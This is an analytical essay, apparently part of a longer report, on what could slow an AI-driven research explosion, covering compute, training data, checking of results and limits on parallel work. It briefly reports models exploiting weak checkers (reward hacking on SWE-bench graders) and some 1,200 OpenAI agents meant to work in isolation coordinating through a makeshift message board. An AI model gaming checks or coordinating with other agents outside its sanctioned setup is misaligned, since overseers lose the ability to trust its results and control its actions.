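Amodei considers six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). But six weeks makes very little difference to when a new medicine or material arrives. OpenAI's two training pauses total 25 days, and chip factories and builders kept working throughout. Once a pause ends, the company can use any chips that arrived in the meantime.

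A lower growth rate causes a much longer delay. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, it takes about two and a half years to increase tenfold and five years to increase a hundredfold. If budgets stop rising and growth falls to 1.5-fold a year, the same increases take about 5.7 and 11.4 years.

OpenAI's monitoring overhead falls between the two. If it applied to all of a company's compute, the same chips would do about 17 per cent less useful work. If compute grew 2.5-fold a year, new chips would make up that loss in about two and a half months. Growth would continue at the same rate, but from a slightly lower level.

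A pause repeated with every model can reduce the rate of growth. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. If a company trained such a model every four months and could do nothing useful during the wait, each cycle would be about 12 per cent longer. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, also wants the law to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days, which would lengthen the same cycle by 50 to 75 per cent. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could continue with the previous model.

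A fixed wait would matter more if AI progress accelerated. In the 17-month calculation of an intelligence explosion, the ninth doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes only about 15 days. If each doubling depended on a newly trained model, a 14-day wait would almost double that time, and a 90-day wait would make it about seven times as long.

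## Training data and slow feedback

More chips help training only if there is useful data to train on. Language models learn from three main kinds of data. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in text that comes mostly from the web. It then learns to imitate demonstrations by experts, such as a banker building a financial model step by step. Finally, it practises on tasks whose results a program can check.

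### The stock of human text

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) compared the supply of public text with the amount models use. A 2024 revision estimated that the indexed web holds about 510 trillion tokens, though the figure could be anywhere from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Developers would discard most of this as low quality but could train on the rest several times, which makes the effective stock about 400 trillion. The largest training sets then held around 10 trillion tokens and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, they would reach 400 trillion in a little over four years. The median forecast for using up the stock was 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2032.

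If training datasets keep growing 2.4-fold a year, even doubling the stock of text would delay the date when it runs out by less than ten months. Private text from social media and messaging apps would add about a year and a half, but using it would raise serious privacy and legal problems. Ten million people typing full time for a year would produce about 70 trillion words and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

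In 2026, Chan and colleagues wrote that internet data will grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress past 2028. They take this forecast from Villalobos and colleagues and add no new measurements. Villalobos and colleagues thought developers would probably get round the shortage with synthetic data, other types of data and more efficient learning. Something like this has happened so far. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) suggests that a shortage of good text held back progress in 2025, but that reinforcement learning kept up the overall pace.

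### Learning from checked attempts

The main way round the shortage is reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards:

1. The model attempts the same task many times, often hundreds or thousands.
2. A checker scores each attempt.
3. Training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the successful attempts.
4. The improved model tries again, or moves on to harder tasks.

The successful attempts give the company new training data, produced with computing power instead of collected from people. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists suitable checkers, including proof-checking programs such as Lean for mathematics, automated tests for code, and the final result for games. Such checks are fast, use few resources, and usually give the same answer each time.

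A model has to succeed at a task occasionally before it can learn from practice. If it solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, a batch of 1,000 attempts has a 63 per cent chance of containing a success. If it solves the problem once in a million tries, the chance is 0.1 per cent, and the model will almost certainly learn nothing from the batch. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out that companies therefore still need expert demonstrations to make success likely enough for practice to work. He says each skill takes at least hundreds of experts.

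Somebody also has to build the tasks. *UI-Mate* (2026), a system that operates computers through the screen, requires each practice task to have a checker that gives the starting state a score of 0 and a correctly finished state a score of 1. A checker can meet both conditions and still accept bad work. If the task is to save a report as a PDF, for example, a checker that only looks for a file with the right name would also accept a blank page. *UI-Mate* automates the writing of tasks because doing it by hand is expensive, and it uses a second stage to test and repair the checkers.

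A model can learn to exploit such a gap in a checker. Tom Reed, a former GovAI researcher, notes in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that human maintainers would reject almost half of the submissions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs. Making good tasks can also require scarce experts. Peter McIntyre's company, Trajectory Labs, builds practice environments that train models to resist malicious instructions. He told the news site Transformer, in *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, that the work needs top specialists in attacking AI systems and there are only so many to hire.

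### When results are slow, noisy or expensive

Such practice is much harder in biology than in AI research, because each result takes longer and costs more.

Suppose a model needs 100 rounds of practice with 1,000 attempts in each. If each attempt is a program that takes a minute to test, 1,000 machines can test them all in under two hours. Testing would take more than eight years if the attempts were molecules that each needed a month of tests on cells, even if a laboratory could test all 1,000 in a round at once. The rounds can't overlap because the model has to learn from each one to improve its attempts in the next. At $100 per molecule, the tests would cost $10 million. If the measurements are noisy, the laboratory has to repeat them, and halving the random error takes four times as many tests, which would raise the cost to $40 million.

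Between rounds, the model could practise on old results or in a simulation. But a simulation checks answers well only where it matches reality, and a model could learn to exploit the simulation's errors as it exploits a weak software test. Villalobos and colleagues expect that AI will probably have to learn from real-world interaction, such as experiments, to surpass human knowledge of the world.

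### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise output in the rest of the economy. The feedback loop in AI research needs only the narrow ones. An AI system might get steadily better at finding faster ways to train models, because it can test each idea on a computer, but hardly improve at predicting which drugs will damage the liver, because that requires patient data nobody has collected.

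As an illustration, suppose that narrow capability rises in line with algorithmic efficiency, A. Broad capability depends equally on A and on real-world data, D, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5:

broad capability = 2 / (1/A + 1/D)

Suppose A grows by a factor of 2 in the first year, 4 in the second, 8 in the third and 16 in the fourth, while the data grow by a factor of 1.5 every year.

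| Year | Algorithmic efficiency | Real-world data | Broad capability | Growth in broad capability over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.7-fold |
| 2 | 8 | 2.3 | 3.5 | 2.0-fold |
| 3 | 64 | 3.4 | 6.4 | 1.8-fold |
| 4 | 1,024 | 5.1 | 10.1 | 1.6-fold |

Algorithmic efficiency accelerates throughout. Broad capability speeds up briefly, then its growth falls back towards that of the data.

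Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration could extend beyond AI research to much of mathematics and programming, where results are also easy to check. A better encryption method might therefore arrive years before a better drug.

They also think that gains on easily checked tasks might eventually spill over to other tasks, but there is little direct evidence of this. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) used small language models and separately varied which tasks the model practised on and whether a checker or a reward model (a second AI model that rates answers) scored the attempts. Practising on ordinary chat requests with a reward model improved mathematics almost as much as practising on mathematics with a checker. But with a checker, gains on open-ended tasks levelled off whatever the model practised on.

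These experiments covered only single answers without extended reasoning, so their results may not apply to agents that work for days. A reward model also can't replace an experiment, because it can rate a drug proposal but can't determine whether the drug works. Still, the result is consistent with how companies behave. According to Reed, an engineer at Mechanize, a firm that builds practice environments, typically spends a week fixing one failure observed in a leading model. Demand for such work would be lower if skills transferred widely.

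### How much past progress came from data

Forecasters often divide AI progress into compute and algorithms, and count whatever compute doesn't explain as algorithmic. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that much of this remainder comes from better data. His main example is Qwen3, which has practically the same architecture and training setup as the older Llama 2 but performs far better. He attributes the difference almost entirely to Qwen3's training set, which is larger and more closely matches the tasks people care about. Millidge bases this on experience and admits that, without detailed evidence, it is "theoretically just vibes". He proposes training old and new designs on both old and new data, with the same compute, to see where the gains come from.

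*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on Patel's website, reports an experiment much like this. The team chose one public model design and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on different combinations of design and dataset. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, while better designs reduced it 3.7-fold. Changing both reduced it about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year.

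The experiment supports Millidge, but only for small models and a set of fairly easy benchmarks. The largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, far fewer than it takes to train a leading model. Small models have little capacity, so they gain more than large ones from carefully chosen text. The comparison also leaves out improvements that matter only at large scale, and it leaves out the earlier move to the Transformer because the oldest design tested, GPT-2, already used that architecture.

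Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that data and scale-dependent algorithms are both important. Of the two, better data more easily explains why models recently improved without much growth in training compute. But some studies that tried to exclude synthetic data and models trained on other models' outputs still found very fast progress.

If Millidge is right, the estimates of r in AI research partly measure how quickly companies have filtered the web and copied human experts. Progress from this work could slow once the data are as good as the best experts can make them. After that, AI systems would have to create better examples than any that exist. Forethought expects this to be harder but still possible, because setting a difficult problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it.

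Forethought also describes a "paradigm tax". Today's models learned about the Transformer from millions of tutorials, discussions and pieces of code, and no such material will exist for a technique that AI has just invented. AI systems could write it, but that would take time and compute. Forethought would be surprised if all these problems together more than doubled the length of a software-driven intelligence explosion. Doubling would extend Chan and colleagues' 17 months to 34.

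Forethought argues that progress would still accelerate because the handicap would be about the same at every stage. In the 17-month calculation, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes 76 per cent as long as the one before, and that ratio would stay the same if every doubling took twice as long. But if good data became steadily harder to make, the handicap would grow, and an increase of about 32 per cent with each doubling would cancel the acceleration. Nobody has yet measured the handicap above human level, so Forethought's case that it would stay constant rests on reasoning.

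Progress through data could also be easier to automate. Ryan Greenblatt, quoted in the experiment on Patel's website, notes that automated researchers could test many of these improvements simply by training models on different data and comparing the results. Millidge, by contrast, now expects advanced AI somewhat later, because companies wouldn't need so many expert examples if their models could learn as people do.

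### Learning from less data

Better learning methods could reduce the need for data. Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, up to about a million times as many. Larger models learn more from the same text, but he calculates from a published scaling law that even an infinitely large one would still need about a tenth as much data. Closing the rest of the gap would take different methods, and he doubts that companies have made much progress on them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an opposing view that most algorithmic progress has had the same effect as adding data, which would mean data won't become a bottleneck.

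Tom Davidson of Forethought told Transformer that AI would probably solve this problem quickly, since people show that efficient learning is possible. Forethought also argues that learning methods transfer between fields much better than trained models do. For example, AlphaZero used one method to master both chess and Go, even though a model trained on chess can't play Go. Automated researchers could therefore develop a method on digital tasks, then apply it to a modest amount of real-world data. If 1,000 people in a job recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, they would provide about 300 years of experience. Forethought guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of a software-driven intelligence explosion, though it acknowledges firms might refuse to share their data.

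Reed replies that efficient learning can't help where the data don't exist. The web has plenty of advice on negotiating or running a company, but few step-by-step records of anyone doing either. He also doubts that researchers confined to a data centre could tell which learning method works best on real problems without testing the methods on those problems. He told Transformer that recording workers would take months, that the first attempt would fail, and that many such delays could lengthen the transition by several years.

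Forethought's plan is more convincing for existing jobs than for new science. An AI system could learn how biologists work from recordings of 1,000 of them, but not the result of an experiment that none of them has run. More efficient learning would still help by reducing the number of experiments the system needs. In the molecule example, each round would still take a month, but a model that needed 10 rounds instead of 100 would finish in ten months instead of about eight years.

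## Research judgement and the checking of results

AI training and benchmarks both start with a chosen task and a way to score the answer, but research often has neither. Somebody has to decide which question to pursue, when to abandon an approach, and whether a result is right and worth having. If people keep making those decisions, they will limit the pace of research however fast AI does the rest.

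### Choosing what to pursue

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI's research judgement in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave AI agents the main question of each paper and asked them to write a publishable paper on it. The agents couldn't find the answers online, and the original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, graded the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when new data differ systematically from the data a model relies on.

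Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing credits and full web access. The original authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 and the other 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

The authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas. But the agents tested them on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets and dropped the hypotheses after the first poor results. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other agent ruled out six approaches within 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

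Neither agent made good use of criticism. Both could send drafts to AI reviewers, including one that saw only the finished paper. Over fifteen rounds of revision, that reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections the human experts later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They never started over with a new approach, although both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

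The engineering went much better. The agents searched the literature, repaired faulty servers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished documents with little human help. Before the test, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The collaborators' median estimate was a 30 per cent chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. They were too pessimistic about the engineering, which is a reason to be cautious about any list of tasks that AI will find difficult.

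Two papers can't establish a general limit. The graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The agents had to submit a paper and could not report that they had found no answer. Some members of the core team have publicly doubted that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, and the paper discloses this bias. A second run on the data question, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in similar ways, except that this agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had limited the model's abilities in AI research. They plan to repeat the test with newer models.

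### How much human judgement research needs

Other evidence is more favourable to AI. Anthropic has reported a test in which Claude Mythos Preview chose a better next step than the company's researchers 64 per cent of the time. This is compatible with the failures that Kirgis and colleagues saw. Their agents also made sensible small corrections, such as rerunning an experiment after criticism, but failed to decide that the whole project needed a new start, which is a larger decision than choosing the next step.

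At OpenAI, people still had to intervene in over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours, according to a Help Net Security report from September. Even brief interventions would be a problem at the scale that Chan and colleagues imagine. If a company had 5,000 staff and 20 million automated researchers, each employee would supervise 4,000 of them, with about seven seconds per working day for each. A workforce of that size is useful only if it needs almost no supervision, or if other AI systems supervise it.

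Companies can partly make up for weak judgement by testing more ideas. If a researcher's ideas work one time in 20 and an agent's one time in 100, the agent needs five times as many experiments for each success. That is practical when an experiment takes minutes on one chip, but not when it takes weeks on thousands. The company also needs a clear measure of success. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan expect agents to make fast progress where such a measure exists, as in making models run more efficiently. They doubt that this will lead to explosive progress, though they say nobody yet knows how much of AI research depends on open-ended work.

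AI researchers disagree about what happens once agents can do most of the work. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025, including eleven current or former employees of leading AI companies and nine academics. Most described a gradual path from coding assistants to autonomous AI developers. At first, the need for human oversight would limit the speed-up. One professor said that later "the human will become the bottleneck, the companies will try to remove the humans". Ten participants also mentioned the trade-off between using scarce chips for research and using them to serve customers.

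The participants disagreed about how soon this would happen, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers. Company researchers have seen more of the unreleased systems, but they also have more reason to believe in them. The interviews are weak evidence of what the whole field thinks, because the study invited only 182 people and chose some of them for having written about self-improving AI. The interviews also took place before AI agents took over much of the coding at companies such as Anthropic.

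### When producing is cheaper than checking

Suppose a field produces 100 results a month and its reviewers can check 120. If AI triples production and nothing else changes, the number of checked results rises by only a fifth, from 100 to 120 a month, and the backlog grows by 180 a month. The field then has to find more reviewers, check each result less carefully, or let machines do the checking.

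In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a software company set a target of using AI to double the number of code changes each engineer completed in a month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. Changes per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. Some of that increase came from company-wide trends, and the paper's main estimate is that AI increased the number of changes 1.46-fold.

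The company was also growing, so the total number of changes rose 3.1-fold. The number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold, which roughly doubled the load on each reviewer. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that received an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Only 21 per cent of changes received a written comment from a human reviewer, down from 39 per cent. Since the total had tripled, the number of changes without such a comment roughly quadrupled.

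Quality did not visibly drop. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and AI-written changes were not followed by an unusual number of bug fixes. Much of the earlier reviewing may have contributed little, in which case the company removed a bottleneck and lost almost nothing. But these measures do not capture security flaws, outages, or code that becomes harder to maintain over time. He and colleagues regard the company as close to an ideal case, because it did not limit spending on AI tools and had many new projects, where the gains were largest.

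Relaxing checks in this way would be harder in science, because faulty software often fails soon after people start using it, whereas a wrong finding can stand until somebody tries to build on it. Peer review is already unreliable. NeurIPS twice gave the same papers to two separate committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. According to Kirgis and colleagues, about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the process. This randomness is easier to exploit when papers are easy to produce. If reviewers mistakenly accept one weak paper in ten, someone who submits 20 weak papers can expect two acceptances and doesn't have to disclose the 18 rejections.

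### OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

Mathematics should be the easiest science to check, because a computer can verify a proof. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts that an unreleased model had produced, grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and most results took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

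A day later, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it. The company also revised 14 others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). OpenAI says its own audit found the error, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. That later Infobae article, published on 29 November, still reports three withdrawals.

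Three of the 722 have been withdrawn, but people have not checked them all, so the true error rate could be higher. About 42 per cent of the main results have a proof in Lean, the proof-checking program. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. He found seven relevant, and only one of those had a Lean proof.

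At a week each, an expert would need about seven working years to check all 372 families. Mathematicians could share that work, but only a few people may know enough to judge any one problem. Errors also spread when later results build on unchecked ones, as happened with the three withdrawn papers. If each result had a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, a proof that relied on ten of them would have about a 40 per cent chance of using at least one wrong result.

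Lean can remove much of this work. When a complete Lean proof passes the checker, readers no longer have to examine each step, but they still have to check that the theorem stated in Lean is the one they care about. For example, a mistaken definition can leave out all the difficult cases, and Lean will then confirm a correct proof of an easier theorem.

The written paper can also differ from the proof that the computer checked. In September, OpenAI published a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, along with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then showed that the two did not match, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Lean has therefore not verified the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean proof probably solves the problem, and OpenAI says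 its models may have found two separate proofs.

Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new or whether the ideas behind it are credited. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, announced in August, used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. A proof can also pass verification without being understandable. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes a mathematician who tried to read one of the 722 manuscripts, on a problem he knew well, and said that as a journal editor he would have thrown it "straight into the bin".

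How much people need to understand a result depends on what they want to use it for. An engineer can use a verified algorithm without understanding why it works, but a mathematician who wants to apply a proof's method to another problem has to follow the argument or rely on an AI system that can.

Machine checking of proofs is already fairly fast. OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to produce its Navier–Stokes solution, and translating the solution into Lean and verifying it took another 17, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. If translation stays that fast, companies could soon verify most proofs before publishing them. Human approval can take longer. On 26 October, OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is mathematically sound. The company has kept the 1,147-page proof private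 while a committee of five physicists decides whether the proof is convincing.

### More papers and more progress

Other sciences have no equivalent of Lean, so more results could leave them with a longer queue of results to check and little extra knowledge. In *Could AI slow science?*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2025) argue that the number of papers has grown enormously without a matching rise in progress, which suggests that the bottleneck is something other than production. They compare using AI to write more papers to adding lanes to a motorway when the traffic is queuing at a tollbooth. AI could even slow progress if it fills journals with errors, or if good predictions let researchers keep using a theory they should replace. For example, astronomers once improved the predictions of an Earth-centred model by adding circles to it, which made it easier to keep the wrong model.

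This argument explains how AI could slow science, but it isn't evidence that AI has done so. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, published in *Nature*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for effects in 41.3 million papers from the natural sciences. They used a language model to identify papers whose research had used AI, then compared those papers and their authors with the rest. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers, received 4.84 times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. But research that used AI covered a 4.63 per cent smaller range of topics and was associated with 22 per cent less engagement between scientists. Hao and colleagues suggest that AI draws researchers towards subjects with plenty of data.

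The comparison can't show that AI caused these differences, because productive scientists with large budgets may be more likely to use it. He and colleagues found this problem at the software company, where early adopters were completing far more changes than other developers before they started using AI. They therefore compared each developer with his or her own earlier record, which reduced the estimated gain. The narrower focus could have a similar explanation if AI was first useful in fields that already concentrated on a few large datasets.

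Even if AI did cause the narrowing, a threefold increase in good research would easily outweigh a 5 per cent reduction in the range of topics, unless the missing topics were unusually important. But paper and citation counts can't show how much of the extra research was good. Most of the papers in the study predate AI agents that can carry out a project, so it is a better guide to how scientists have used AI as a tool than to what automated researchers would do.

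### AI as reviewer

AI could also do much of the checking. In *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) expects AI to eventually both write and review papers, because human reviewers cannot keep up. He proposes that reviewers mostly ignore the prose, since good writing no longer shows that the author worked carefully.

AI reviewers already find real problems. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) asked 45 scientists to assess reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They judged that 81.8 per cent of the points raised only by AI reviewers were correct. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) surveyed authors and committee members from the AAAI conference and found that 53.9 per cent thought the AI reviews were useful, although 49.4 per cent said the reviews had missed points that a person would probably have caught.

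One weakness of AI reviewers is that they resemble one another. In the *Nature* comparison, two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9 per cent of the time, compared with 3.4 per cent for two people. Three reviewers who each catch 80 per cent of serious errors would together miss fewer than 1 per cent if their misses were independent, but 20 per cent if they all missed the same ones. Adding copies of a reviewer therefore helps much less than adding a different kind of reviewer.

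Replication could provide an independent check, at least for research done on a computer. Kirgis and colleagues note that AI agents can now reproduce published computational studies far better than they could two years ago. An agent can rerun the analysis behind a laboratory finding, but it can't tell whether the original measurements were right unless somebody repeats the experiment.

AI selection could save a great deal of human work without being very accurate. Suppose AI produces 1,000 results, of which 100 are valuable, and a second AI system passes on 90% of the valuable ones and 10% of the others. People then read 180 results instead of 1,000, and half of those 180 are valuable. It is not known whether AI reviewers are that accurate. In the tests by Kirgis and colleagues, they correctly rejected two weak papers, but the tests included no strong paper for them to accept. The filter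 in this example would also discard ten valuable results, which might be the most original ones if it judges new work by its resemblance to past successes.

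## Research steps that must follow one another

Even with perfect judgement and instant checking, research would take time, because researchers can't plan some experiments until earlier ones have finished. Suppose a project needs six rounds of experiments, each lasting three weeks and planned from the results of the one before. Its serial time, the time taken by steps that must follow one another, is 18 weeks. A thousand researchers could run a thousand experiments in every round and still need 18 weeks. Only shorter or fewer rounds would help. Halving the length of each round would cut the total to nine weeks, and learning enough from each round to need only four would cut it to 12.

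### Running experiments in advance

A team can reduce the number of rounds by running experiments before it knows which ones it will need. Suppose each experiment in the project has ten possible results, and each result requires a different follow-up. Running all ten follow-ups alongside the first experiment combines two rounds into one. Doing this for each pair of rounds takes 33 experiments instead of six, and the project finishes in nine weeks. Combining all six rounds would cut the time to three weeks but take 111,111 experiments.

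Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, a study of US Air Force research, found that parallel projects may be most efficient in the early, less expensive stages of development. In AI research, that would favour using parallel projects for small test runs rather than full-scale training.

Researchers could not try everything at once, even with unlimited chips. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) imagines testing every possible version of a model with 10 trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Even if each parameter could take only two values, storing all the versions would require a structure so large that light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

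### Trammell's limit on parallel research

A company that doubles all its factories, workers and materials can at least double its output by doing the same thing twice. But when two research teams do the same work, they produce the same idea twice, and the second copy is worth almost nothing. Standard growth models allow for some duplication by setting λ, the gain from adding researchers, below 1. However, they keep λ the same no matter how many researchers there already are, which implies that a large enough team could make any advance in however short a time.

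Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line might let them run more tests in parallel, but someone would first have to build it.

He therefore adds a second input, "parallelization technology", which covers the means of dividing research into tasks, coordinating them and recombining the results. One example is Anthropic's software for running teams of AI agents. Useful research effort is then whichever is smaller:

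useful research effort = min(E, P)

Here E is the raw supply of research inputs, and P is the amount that current methods can use at once. If a company had 20 million automated researchers but could coordinate only 100,000, the other 19.9 million would add nothing until its methods improved.

Trammell distinguishes three cases once AI does all the research.

| How fast parallelization technology improves | Effect on AI progress |
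|---|---|
| At least as fast as research inputs grow | The standard result holds, so progress explodes if r is above 1 |
| More slowly than research inputs, but faster than steady growth requires | Progress still explodes, but more slowly |
| Only fast enough to sustain steady growth | The growth rate may rise, but it doesn't keep rising |

Estimates of r, the returns to research effort, are therefore less useful for forecasting than they seemed. An r below 1 still rules out an explosion with fixed inputs, but an r above 1 no longer guarantees one. If Trammell is right that a shortage of research inputs has usually held back progress more than a shortage of ways to use them, past data can't settle whether an explosion would occur.

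Nobody has measured how much P rises as software improves, but the equation behind the 17-month calculation gives a rough idea of how much it would have to rise for progress to accelerate. Suppose P limits research from the start and rises by φ per cent for every 1 per cent improvement in software quality. For φ up to 1, progress accelerates if φ × r is above 1. With the r of 1.39 that Chan and colleagues used, P must rise by more than 65 per cent each time software quality doubles. If it rises by 80 per cent, the pace of progress takes about 35 months to increase tenfold instead of 17. If it rises by only 50 per cent, each doubling of software quality takes about 14 per cent longer than the last.

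A limit on parallel work would also reduce the initial speedup from automation. Under the chess estimates, a thousandfold increase in research labour would raise the pace of research about 15-fold. If current methods could use only 50 times as much labour as before, the pace would rise less than fivefold.

The robot factory is a convincing argument that some limit exists, but it doesn't show where the limit is for AI research. If companies could already coordinate 20 million automated researchers, the limit would hardly matter in the next few years. Extra researchers might also become less useful gradually rather than all at once. A note in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which credits the idea to Trammell, suggests that a growing population of AI researchers would take on the most easily divided tasks first. Each further group would then add less than the one before.

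### Coordinating copies of a model

AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people. New copies of a model can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment records without years of training. They are also unlikely to leave and start a rival company. Trammell expects the change from human to automated research to bring a large one-time increase in the number of researchers who can usefully work together. After that, progress could again depend on finding better ways to divide the work.

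AI agents have already coordinated on a large scale without anyone planning it. Before the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI had assigned tasks to about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board. Dividing up a research programme is harder than sharing information about one target, because somebody has to decide which lines of work deserve more effort and how the results fit together.

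Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, as AI reviewers do. If copies rated how promising an experiment is and their errors had a correlation of 0.2, the average of a million ratings would be only about as accurate as the average of five independent ones, because the shared errors don't cancel out. Trammell similarly argues that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

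He calls the lack of diversity among today's models a severe limitation but expects it to be temporary. Developers can change an AI model far more than anyone can change a human brain, so further training could eventually make a team of AI researchers more varied than a human one.

### An experiment with more agents

Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as speeding up the training of NanoGPT, and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. The results would show when extra agents start mostly repeating each other's work or getting in each other's way. Researchers could then repeat the test with better coordination software to see whether larger groups became useful.

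The fixed time limit matters because returns can diminish for two reasons. Extra agents may duplicate work, or the problem may get harder as the agents use up the easy improvements. Progress in METR's earlier NanoGPT test levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending, but the test can't distinguish between these reasons. Comparing 100 agents working for one day with ten agents working for ten days could help do so. Both groups would have 100 agent-days, but the smaller group could learn from more rounds of results. If it made much more progress, serial time would be an important limit.

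Past improvements to NanoGPT could also provide evidence. If each of two changes helps as much without the other as with it, researchers could have found both at the same time. If the second helps only after the first has been made, researchers probably had to find them in that order. But even a clear result for NanoGPT might not apply to frontier models, where each experiment can take much longer.

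### The length of training runs

Training a model is also a serial process. Each step slightly changes the model's parameters, and the next step starts from the new values. More chips can process more data in each step, but they have to exchange results before the next step begins, so adding chips shortens a run only up to a point. Training runs can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues consider them the most significant slow process in AI research, but found no direct evidence of how much such processes would limit progress.

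Epoch AI examined 38 large language models in 2025 and found that frontier training runs had become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. It expects this growth to stop at around nine months, because a company that starts later can use better chips and algorithms. Suppose a company wants a finished model by a certain date. Starting earlier gives it more training time but commits it to older technology. If technology improves at a continuous rate g per year, the value of a run lasting L years is proportional to

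L × e^(−gL)

The best length for a training run is L = 1/g, where g is the continuous annual growth rate of algorithmic efficiency and computing power per dollar combined. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and that the computing power a dollar buys improves 1.35-fold. Together they improve about fourfold, so g is about 1.4 and the best length is 8.6 months, or 6.1 to 14.2 months allowing for uncertainty in the trends. Epoch AI's central estimate is that runs will reach this limit in May 2027, though it could be any time from August 2025 to September 2029.

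Longer training runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. If runs stop getting longer, that growth will slow unless companies use more chips for each run. For example, if training compute is growing 4.5-fold a year, removing the 1.4-fold contribution from longer runs would reduce growth to about 3.2-fold a year.

Faster progress would also make shorter runs worthwhile. If algorithms improved ten times as fast and hardware kept its present pace, the best run length in this calculation would fall to about one month. A one-month run would use about an eighth as much compute on the same chips, but algorithms improving at that rate would make up the difference in a little over two months. The calculation is too optimistic if the most valuable improvements work only in large runs.

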